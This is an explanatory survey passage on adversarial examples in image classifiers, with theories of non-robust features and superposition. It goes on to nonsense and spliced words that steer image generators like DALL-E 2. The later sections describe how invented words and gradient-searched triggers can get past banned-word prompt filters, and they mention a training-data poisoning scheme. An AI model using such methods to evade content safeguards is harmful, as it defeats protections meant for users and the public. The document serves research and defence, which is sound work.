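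For each training photograph x, they picked another photograph at random and altered it with gradient steps until it produced nearly the same response as x in the robust classifier's last internal layer. The steps minimised ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖, where x_r is the altered image and g gives that layer's response. They gave the new image the label of x. Since they had picked the starting photograph without regard to that label, anything left over from it could not help a classifier predict the label.

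They then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. The perturbation limit here applies to the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. A length of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values moves each one by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

| Training method and images | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
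|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a classifier that was right on 48% of photographs under the weaker attack, compared with 4% for a classifier trained on the originals. The vulnerability of a network after ordinary training therefore depends on the data. Filtering through an ordinary classifier provided no protection (last row), so the filtering procedure alone does not explain the improvement. The results were the same when the new classifier had a different architecture from the one used as a filter, so the images were not simply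 carrying a copy of the filter's weights.

The protection was only partial, and some of the shortfall arose because the filtered images look different from real photographs. On test images filtered in the same way, the new classifier was 62% accurate under the weaker attack. The method also needs a robust classifier to begin with, and Ilyas and colleagues compare it to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The experiment shows that changing the data can affect how vulnerable a classifier is, but it doesn't offer a way to get robustness without adversarial training.

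### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second experiment kept the invisible patterns and made the visible content useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a target class, and perturbed the photograph by a length of at most 0.5 until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the photograph with that class. A person looking through the new training set would see normal photographs with apparently incorrect labels.

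They made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose the target class at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat", every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They then trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on unperturbed photographs.

On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, accuracy was 63.3% after training on the random labels and 43.7% after training on the shifted ones. The second figure is more striking because every cat in that training set was labelled "deer", yet the classifier often identified ordinary cats correctly. The training images labelled "cat" were photographs of birds, each with a perturbation that made the first classifier label it a cat. The new classifier must have learned something from those perturbations that is also present in real photographs of cats.

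On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the corresponding accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. These figures are harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories in the simplified set. If the test photographs are spread evenly over those categories, always answering "dog" would be right more than half the time.

Learning the perturbations helped the new classifiers recognise real photographs, so the perturbations must share patterns with real photographs and were not just quirks of one network. These patterns were not specific to the training photographs either, because the classifiers also scored 44% (shifted labels) and 55% (random labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

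A control experiment confirmed that the perturbations mattered. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the shifted-label experiment with perturbations made on a robust classifier. The new classifier learned to call cats "deer", as expected from its training data, and gave the true label for 5.8% of test photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. With perturbations made on an ordinary classifier, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2% respectively.

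These results also suggest why perturbations transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features for one network should affect others too. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on shifted-label images made with a single network. The architectures that learned most from the images were also the ones most often fooled by that network's perturbations. This pattern fits their explanation, although five architectures is a small sample.

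### Objections from other researchers

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the wrong-label experiments. The disagreement was therefore about what the results mean.

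The new classifiers might have learned from faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling it has no relation to the labels, but a perturbation towards "cat" might raise it by 0.1 and one towards "dog" might lower it by 0.1. A classifier could learn the correct direction from that small difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear model on robust features alone. After training on the random labels, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so robust features do leak some information about the labels. After training on the shifted labels, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing.

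Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the shifted labels partly to exclude this leak. In the cat-and-dog example, swapping the labels leaves the feature strongly tied to the wrong label, and a change of 0.1 cannot reverse that. The shifted-label result is therefore the better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

Another objection was that the perturbations might be unnecessary. In the essay *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019), lead author of the trigger-word study, described an experiment without them. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only until it was about 63% accurate, then used it to label the training photographs. He trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had labelled wrongly, with those wrong labels. The new network still labelled 49.7% of ordinary test photographs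 correctly.

Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them is an indirect form of distillation. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels, classified 91% of real digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that information passes from one network to the next, but argue that it helps only if it concerns useful features. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network that learns this association will do better than chance on real frogs. Their answer is reasonable, but Wallace's result still weakens the original argument. High accuracy after training on wrong labels does not by itself show that the network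 learned invisible patterns, because visible ones such as a green background can have the same effect.

### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made perturbations that fool one network and contain nothing another network can learn from. The standard method takes repeated gradient steps that make the target network more confident in the wrong class. Nakkiran added a second aim, which was to keep ten other networks confident in the correct class. Each step followed the direction

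−( ∇ₓ L(f, x, y_target) + E_i[ ∇ₓ L(f_i, x, y) ] ),

where f is the network under attack, the f_i are the ten others, L is the loss, y is the true class and y_target is the wrong one. Anything in the image that really suggests the wrong class would tend to affect all the networks, so the second term works against it. What remains is mostly peculiar to f.

Both methods fooled f more than 98% of the time. The table shows how often each also fooled a newly trained network in the same way, and what a network learned from images with shifted labels.

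| Method and perturbation limit | Fooled a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training | Accuracy on shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 per value | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, overall length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, overall length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The wrong-label experiment fails with Nakkiran's perturbations because the new network learns the shifted labels from the visible content. He concluded that both kinds of adversarial input are common, and that the search method determines which kind is found.

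Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The network had to tell nearly white images from nearly black ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand very large perturbations. He trained the network on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Perturbing each value by 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data but became vulnerable as it learned to reproduce the incorrect labels.

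Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial inputs come from useful features, and a footnote in the original paper says that other causes are possible. They had claimed that fixing faults in networks will not be enough as long as useful, non-robust features exist. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool new networks.

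The exchange narrowed the claim in the paper's title. Some perturbations exploit useful features, but others exploit faults in a single network. The first kind matters more to an attacker without access to the target, because it transfers and the standard method finds it without special effort. The table also shows that the result depends on the set-up. With the standard method and a limit of 8/255 per value, the new network followed the misleading visible content more often than the invisible patterns (40.4% against 23.7%), whereas in the original experiment the invisible patterns clearly had more influence.

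The definition of a non-robust feature also has problems. Goh showed that a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, although its useful part isn't fragile. Nakkiran considers the definition empty because, on his reading, every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formulas allow mixtures, but argue that mixtures can't explain the shifted-label result, because a perturbation would change only the useless part and the useful part would then teach the new classifier the wrong label.

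Nakkiran also noticed a possible misuse. By symmetry, an attacker who could slightly alter every training photograph, while leaving all the labels correct, could make the trained classifier confuse classes in a chosen pattern. He calculated from the original figures that a classifier trained on such images would give the attacker's intended wrong answer 43.7% of the time.

### When networks store more features than they have room for

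A more recent explanation starts from how networks store information. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. In this explanation, a "feature" is a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer might have one direction for "has wheels" and another for "has fur". The activation along each direction shows how strongly that feature is present.

A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. The cost is interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. If h is the list of activations, a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, reading feature j gives

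v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum on the right is the interference. It stays small on ordinary images because most features are absent from any one picture. An attacker can make many features slightly active at once, in a combination that ordinary images don't produce.

Suppose 200 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with the feature for "cat", and an attacker moves each of them by 0.01 in the direction that raises the reading for "cat". Each adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to that reading. Together they add 0.1, ten times the change to any single feature. If the directions were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.007. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with 3,072 pixel values, with features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights.

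An increase of 0.1 may not be enough to change the answer. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the effect compounds, because each layer passes its distorted features to the next, where the attacker can exploit interference again. They also think interference explains why perturbations look like noise, since the features an attacker changes may have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target.

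### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022, on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. When features are rarely active, such a network stores more of them by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data with different levels of feature activity and attacked each with a perturbation one-tenth the size of a typical input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training of the same toy networks reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability each affected the other.

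Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so they compared versions of one, ResNet18, that had received different strengths of adversarial training. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a long learned list. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations, which they take as a sign of less superposition. An attack with many gradient steps also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack works by activating many features at once. A one-step attack hardly raised the number. This evidence is indirect because something else about robust networks might make their activations easier to reconstruct.

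In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which they could work out the right answer after any perturbation. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the right answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network must pass this information through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes.

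For a linear network, the most damaging perturbation of a given length has a formula:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j).

The matrix W_e maps the input into the bottleneck, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads out the true class and the target class. The attacker therefore changes every input number in proportion to how closely its class's direction aligns with the difference between w_j and w_k. This includes the numbers for classes unrelated to the true or target class.

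Perturbations found by gradient steps closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is unsurprising in a linear network. The stronger result is that when the bottleneck was wide enough for every class to have its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the right answer.

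Results on the same task may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input numbers were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and three other photograph collections. They put a bottleneck just before the final step, which scores the classes. An attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". To test whether overlaps between class directions explained such side effects, they compared how much each attack changed the score of every uninvolved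 class with the change those overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

The narrow bottleneck made the classifier much less accurate. The two-dimensional version labelled only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the best evidence in photographs comes partly from poor classifiers. However, similar effects appeared without a deliberate bottleneck. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

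Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with spare capacity, that weakness may not be superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of real classifiers' vulnerability comes from superposition, though they think it might be the main cause.

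*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that networks do not always become robust by storing fewer features. The study used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network effectively stores before and after adversarial training. The number fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes but rose by up to 100% on tasks with two. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

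These findings may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had less spare capacity because it had to learn the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The two studies also measured superposition differently, and Bereska and colleagues warn that their own numbers are useful for comparing networks but are not literal counts. Still, a network can become more robust while storing more features, so the amount of superposition alone doesn't determine how vulnerable it is. Gorton and Lewis, like Stevinson and colleagues, suspect that the particular pattern of overlaps also matters.

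### Where the two explanations disagree

According to Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is fragile depends on the data and on the perturbations an attacker may use. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. If someone removes the overlaps but leaves the training data alone, a network that still uses the fragile features should remain vulnerable on the first view but become much harder to attack on the second.

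Removing the overlaps eliminated the attacks in the toy task. But that task contains nothing like the invisible patterns in photographs, so it can't show what would happen to a classifier that relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed the photographs and kept the same kind of network, and vulnerability fell. Supporters of superposition could answer that a network trained on filtered photographs has fewer features to store, so its features overlap less.

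The wrong-label experiment is harder for the superposition account to explain. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation contains an interfering mixture of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This would work across different architectures only if the networks had similar overlaps between features. Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps in networks trained from different random starting points, but those networks shared an architecture. Ilyas and colleagues' account doesn't require similar overlaps, because it holds that the features are in the photographs. Repeating the experiment with perturbations made on a network that has little superposition would help to decide between the two accounts. If the superposition account is right, a new network should learn much less from those perturbations.

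The explanations also differ on why robust networks are less accurate. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%. If the network lost accuracy because it gave up information that exists only in fragile patterns, a larger network could not regain that accuracy without becoming vulnerable again. If it lost accuracy because it had to store features with less overlap, a larger network should regain it. A proper test would require changing the overlaps in a full-sized classifier while holding everything else fixed, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

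## The supposed hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

The triggers and perturbations described so far mostly came from white-box searches. In May 2022, Daras and Dimakis reported that they had found unreadable words for a closed model, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, simply by using it. Their paper, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, suggested that the model had developed its own vocabulary, in which "Apoploe vesrreaitais" meant birds. The prompt did produce birds, but probably because it contains pieces of real words, and there is little evidence of anything like a vocabulary.

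### Turning garbled captions into prompts

When a prompt called for text in the picture, DALL-E 2 often produced strings of letters that made no sense. Daras and Dimakis asked it for pictures containing text about a chosen subject, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They then entered the garbled text as a new prompt and looked at what DALL-E 2 drew.

The farmers' subtitles included "Vicootes", which produced images of vegetables when used as a prompt, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Repeating the experiment gave a phrase that produced images of bugs, and a prompt about two whales discussing food gave one that produced images of seafood.

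| Prompt | What DALL-E 2 drew | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds | "Much more robust" than the bug phrase, no figure |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs and pests | About half of the images, with mostly other animals in the rest |
| Vicootes | Vegetables | No figure |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Seafood | No figure |

Daras and Dimakis also tried using the strings like ordinary words. When they put "eating" between the bird phrase and the bug phrase, some of the images showed birds eating bugs. When they asked for the bird phrase in several artistic styles, DALL-E 2 kept drawing flying creatures, but sometimes drew an insect instead of a bird.

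Daras and Dimakis's study was short and openly preliminary, and they later presented it at a NeurIPS workshop. They acknowledged that some garbled text led to random images and that robust prompts were hard to find, but they did not report how many strings they had tried. That number matters because a consistent string found after hundreds of failures is much weaker evidence than one found on the first attempt.

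Daras and Dimakis also interpreted their results flexibly. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, but one of their phrases produced images of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. If a related subject counts as a match, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird prompt worked but called its connection to the text in the pictures spurious. According to Bach, DALL-E 2 assembled letters and parts of letters too imprecisely to spell, so the text somewhat resembled the requested words but came out different every time. That could explain why "Vicootes" starts and ends like "vegetables". It also counts against a vocabulary, because the word for vegetables would change with every picture.

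### Tests with added style words

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, challenged the claim on Twitter by adding ordinary words to the prompts. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, adding "3D render" to the phrase that supposedly meant bugs produced sea-related things, and asking for cartoons produced grandmothers. Hilton's best guess, quoted in Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, was random chance, or perhaps that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" looks like the scientific name of a bird or bug. He conceded that it was odd for a nonsense phrase to produce birds every time.

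Daras replied that the "Apoploe" prompt gave birds 10 times out of 10, while "Apodidae", the scientific name for the swift family, gave them only about once. "Apodidae Ploceidae", which adds the name of the weaverbird family, gave them 10 times. Newer strings worked about 4 times out of 10. Because these samples are small, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and four out of ten with anything from about 12% to 74%.

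Daras also argued that the strings worked reliably in easy prompts but not in hard ones, and that an adversarial attack "does not need to work all the time". This is a fair defence of the security concern, since a system that behaves unpredictably one time in ten can still cause trouble. It is a weaker defence of the vocabulary claim, because a word for bugs should still mean bugs when someone adds "cartoon" to the prompt. Daras and Dimakis had conjectured that the strings were adversarial inputs for CLIP's text encoder, which produces the embedding that guides DALL-E 2's image generation. This would explain the images without a hidden language, because the embedding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" would just happen to lie close to that of "bird".

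Aaron Snoswell mistakenly wrote, in an article about the episode for The Conversation, *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, that an older trigger phrase, "zoning tapping fiennes", made a language model produce racist text. That phrase makes a film-review classifier label positive reviews as negative. The racist text came from a different trigger, which Wallace and colleagues made for GPT-2.

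### How pieces of words could lead to birds

The most detailed explanation starts with the way CLIP splits text. Words that are common in CLIP's training captions have their own tokens, while the tokeniser breaks rarer ones into smaller units, as *The Market in the Model* (2026) describes. An invented word has no token of its own, but its pieces may have appeared in many captions. For "Apoploe vesrreaitais", the explanation runs as follows:

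1. The tokeniser breaks "apoploe" into pieces it knows. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*, a newsletter article on the episode, suggests "apo", "plo" and "e".
2. The names Apodidae and Ploceidae start with the same pieces.
3. Captions with such names usually accompany pictures of birds, so CLIP's training ties the pieces to birds.
4. The text encoder combines the pieces into an embedding that lies near those of bird captions.
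5. DALL-E 2 draws a bird, as it would for any other text with a similar embedding.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière proposed the link to the two bird families in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022), but only as a possibility. Daras's counts fit it fairly well. Many words unrelated to birds start with "apo", so "Apodidae" alone might be a weak cue, while the two family names together supply both "apo" and "plo". However, the explanation does not account for "vesrreaitais", which is more than half of the phrase. A direct test would keep "apo" and "plo" and change the rest of the phrase, then change "apo" and "plo" and keep the rest.

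*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes two general findings that make the account more plausible. These encoders do worse than BERT on tests of language understanding, but they strongly associate words with visual attributes. Such an encoder might well associate a fragment of a phrase with an image even if the phrase as a whole is meaningless.

In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator that also uses CLIP's text encoder. They took the embeddings of two nouns, such as "armour" and "spider", and gave the generator the point halfway between them. In 62% of cases, at least two of ten pictures showed both concepts. The generator often drew something recognisable even though no user had typed a prompt corresponding to that point.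 A nonsense string could therefore produce a sensible picture just because its embedding falls among those of real words.

### Words made to order

Millière invented words for chosen subjects, whereas Daras and Dimakis had to use whatever strings DALL-E 2 drew. Millière's first method, macaronic prompting, joins pieces of words for the same thing in several languages and is named after the old term for text that mixes languages. For example, "uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds" ("uccelli", "oiseaux", "Vögel" and "pájaros"), and DALL-E 2 drew birds when prompted with it.

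"Oisvogajaro" worked just as well, although Millière had cut the words at arbitrary points rather than at the boundaries of CLIP's tokens. The tokeniser splits such a string in its own way, so the model may not receive the pieces that Millière joined. That makes it harder to trace the effect to particular tokens, as the explanation of "Apoploe" tries to do.

Spliced words also had some success inside English sentences. DALL-E 2 drew a lizard eating a butterfly for "eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling". Someone who knows the source languages might guess the meaning, so these words are easier to understand than the GPT-2 trigger.

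Millière's second method, evocative prompting, uses made-up words that resemble real ones in look or sound. "Vacyloraxin" produced pictures of medicines, "Woldenbüchel" a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. Imitation Latin species names produced living things, and adding English fragments gave more control, as when "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects. These results support Hilton's guess that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" worked because it resembles a scientific name. Resemblance alone might explain why the phrase produced animals, but not why they were nearly always birds.

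To see whether the words transferred, Millière tried them on DALL-E mini, which has a different design, training set and tokeniser. Many of the spliced words worked on both models, but some failed.

| Invented word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterfly | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterfly | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
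| voiscellpajaraux | Bird | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizard | Lizards | Houses |

Millière suggests that the houses may not be plain failures, since both they and the two strings look French. DALL-E mini may have responded to the general appearance of each word, while DALL-E 2 responded to its pieces. This is possible, but such explanations are easy to find after seeing the result. A stricter test would be to predict the picture for each word before generating it.

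Every spliced word that worked on DALL-E mini also seemed to work on DALL-E 2, but not every word that worked on DALL-E 2 worked on DALL-E mini. Millière took this as a hint that larger models might be more vulnerable, because they learn stronger links between word pieces and pictures in more languages. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question. The evidence is also limited to small sets of sample pictures, with no success rates.

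### Consistent pictures without a meaning

A string that consistently produces similar pictures may still mean nothing to the model, because an image generator always draws something and may fall back on a few stock pictures when it does not recognise the prompt. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied this on Midjourney 6.1, a commercial generator, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognise, including altered words like "tractoajrte", uncommon names and words from Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 resulting pictures, they identified ten "default images", such as a woman with a bird's head, that recurred across unrelated prompts.

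Birds, clouds, trees and flowers were common in these default images, so a nonsense prompt could repeatedly produce birds even if the model did not associate it with them. Default images cannot explain all the results, since different strings produced vegetables, birds and seafood. Researchers should still check what other nonsense prompts produce before deciding that a string stands for a particular thing.

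Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made that comparison on a larger scale. Fraser built 200 invented words from groups of sounds that tend to carry a meaning in English, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush", or "-oid" in "android". Fraser also tested 100 random but pronounceable strings, 50 strings of consonants and four reference words for comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 images for each, 5,664 in all.

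For each of these pictures, Fraser used CLIP to find the most similar other picture, and counted how often the match came from the same string. A string scores 0.5 if this is true of 8 of its 16 pictures. A default image that many strings produce lowers their scores, because its nearest match may come from a different string.

| Type of string | Number | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
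| Built from meaningful sounds | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Reference words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

The reference words were "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus", an invented word that internet users had already found to produce a consistent creature. The constructed words were more consistent than random strings but much less consistent than the reference words. The difference between the first two rows is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). Being pronounceable did not clearly help, since random strings and consonant strings did not differ significantly.

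Fraser attributes the gap to the associations of the sounds, but the words contained a lot of ordinary English. Seven scored a perfect 1.0, and Fraser disqualified four of these as disguised real words. "Skogum", for example, contains the Swedish word for forest and produced images of forests, and "crashor" contains "crash". The remaining three were "snudgeoid", which produced robots, "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which produced a comic-book character. But "crashax" and "broomix" also contain English words, so the rule that excluded "crashor" should have excluded them too.

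This problem goes beyond the top scorers. Fraser made each word by joining one of ten openings, one of ten middles and one of eight endings, and removed a word only if all of it was in the dictionary. At least 20 of the 100 possible opening-middle pairs are English words, including "sloth", "skunk" and "broom". Some of the higher average may therefore come from real words inside the invented ones. Comparing only the strings without such words would show how much the sounds contribute.

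Fraser, the study's only author, tested one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and used no human judges. CLIP's text encoder guided the image generation, and CLIP's image encoder supplied the scores. Fraser says the result may not hold for other generators. The study is good evidence that the parts of an invented word affect what Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws, which agrees with Millière's examples. It cannot show whether the effect comes from the word's sounds or from other words hidden in it, and it provides no direct evidence about DALL-E 2.

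One incidental result supports Hilton's suggestion of chance. The consonant string "wtxmtb" also scored 1.0, and Fraser found no real-world meaning for it. If 1 in 50 nonsense strings scores this high, someone who tries 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. One case is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but it shows why it matters how many strings Daras and Dimakis discarded.

### Searching for the words with gradients

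Daras and Dimakis had suggested white-box attacks on CLIP as a natural way to find more strings. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, adapting the search that Wallace and colleagues had used on language models. A universal semantic trigger is a short, apparently meaningless string that adds a chosen subject or style to the picture, whatever the rest of the prompt describes.

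For an oil-painting trigger, they took captions such as "A man helps a woman on a bike" and made two versions of each. One stated the style openly, and the other had the trigger in front. The search then replaced trigger tokens to minimise

L = Σᵢ [ 1 − sim(e′ᵢ, êᵢ) ],

where e′ᵢ is the embedding of caption i with the trigger, êᵢ is the embedding of the version that states the style, and sim is the cosine similarity. Zhai and colleagues excluded words related to the target, much as the earlier search had excluded opinion words. They needed the parameters of the text encoder, which for many generators anyone can download, but not those of the image generator.

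To measure the effect, they compared each picture with a description of the target, using CLIP:

score = (S_trigger − S_original) / (S_explicit − S_original).

Each S is the similarity between the description and a picture generated from one version of the caption. Suppose the similarity is 0.15 for the original caption, 0.25 for the version that names the style and 0.23 for the version with the trigger. The score is then 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.8, which means the trigger raised the similarity 80% as much as naming the style did.

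On Stable Diffusion 1.4, four-token triggers scored 1.02 for oil painting and 0.81 for snow, while random strings of the same length scored 0.09 and −0.01. People who compared the pictures broadly agreed with these results. Their scores had a maximum of 100, and 50 meant no difference from the original pictures. The oil-painting trigger got 97, the same as the plain instruction, and the snow trigger got 90, against 94 for the plain instruction.

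These results are much stronger than the evidence for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", because Zhai and colleagues chose the subject in advance, tested 1,000 captions they had not used in the search and compared the triggers with random strings. The triggers also worked at other places in a prompt, though they usually worked best at the front or next to the word they were meant to affect. The results confirm that nonsense can steer an image generator that uses CLIP. But Zhai and colleagues found these triggers by deliberate search, and their results give no reason to think that DALL-E 2 was writing meaningful words in its pictures.

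### Could such words defeat a filter?

Many image-generation services check a prompt before drawing anything. The simplest filter refuses any prompt that contains a word from a list of banned words. Daras and Dimakis warned that gibberish might get past such filters, because a nonsense word for a banned subject would not be on the list. They did not test this on a filter.

Millière did not find the original method particularly concerning, because it gives no reliable way to find a string that produces images of a chosen subject. Most garbled text produced nothing consistent when used as a prompt. The procedure also starts by naming the subject in plain words, as in the prompt about vegetables, so a list of banned words would often block an attacker at the first step.

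Spliced words are a greater concern than evocative ones because anyone with a few dictionaries can make one for almost any subject. Evocative words allow less control, and adding real fragments to make them more precise also makes them easier for people and filters to recognise. Millière's examples used harmless subjects, such as butterflies and lizards, so the argument about filters rested on the reasonable assumption that made-up words would work the same way for forbidden subjects.

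Zhai and colleagues later found triggers for several kinds of prohibited or sensitive content on Stable Diffusion and tried some of them on Midjourney. Some failed on Midjourney versions 5 and 6 and others worked, though the evidence is a set of example pictures, not a success rate. *MacPrompt* (2026) automated the splicing of words to attack image generators. Lists of banned words are therefore a weak defence on their own, even though the first DALL-E 2 strings posed little danger.

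Millière discussed several remedies. Developers can remove harmful pictures from the training data, but a capable generator may still combine harmless concepts into a harmful scene. A service can refuse any word missing from a large multilingual dictionary, but this would block many names and typing errors along with invented words. It can also check the finished picture with an image classifier, or find the words closest to the picture in CLIP's embedding space and compare them with its list of banned words. Checks on the picture do not depend on how the user disguised the request.

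### Newer image generators

Current image generators such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana have stronger text encoders than earlier ones and can write legible text in a picture, according to *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A generator that spells correctly no longer produces the garbled captions from which Daras and Dimakis took their strings.

Some services also have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image generator receives it. The rewriting model may replace a nonsense word, interpret it or leave it unchanged, so the same string could have different effects across services. Li and colleagues also list checks on finished pictures among the usual safeguards. These checks make a disguised word less useful for getting forbidden content, even if the generator still responds to it.

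Larger text encoders have not made generators reliable with unfamiliar words. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, whose encoders include the language models T5 and Qwen3. They replaced each token's embedding with its average over unrelated sentences, which removed the influence of the rest of the prompt. For simple prompts, these averages were often enough to produce a good picture.

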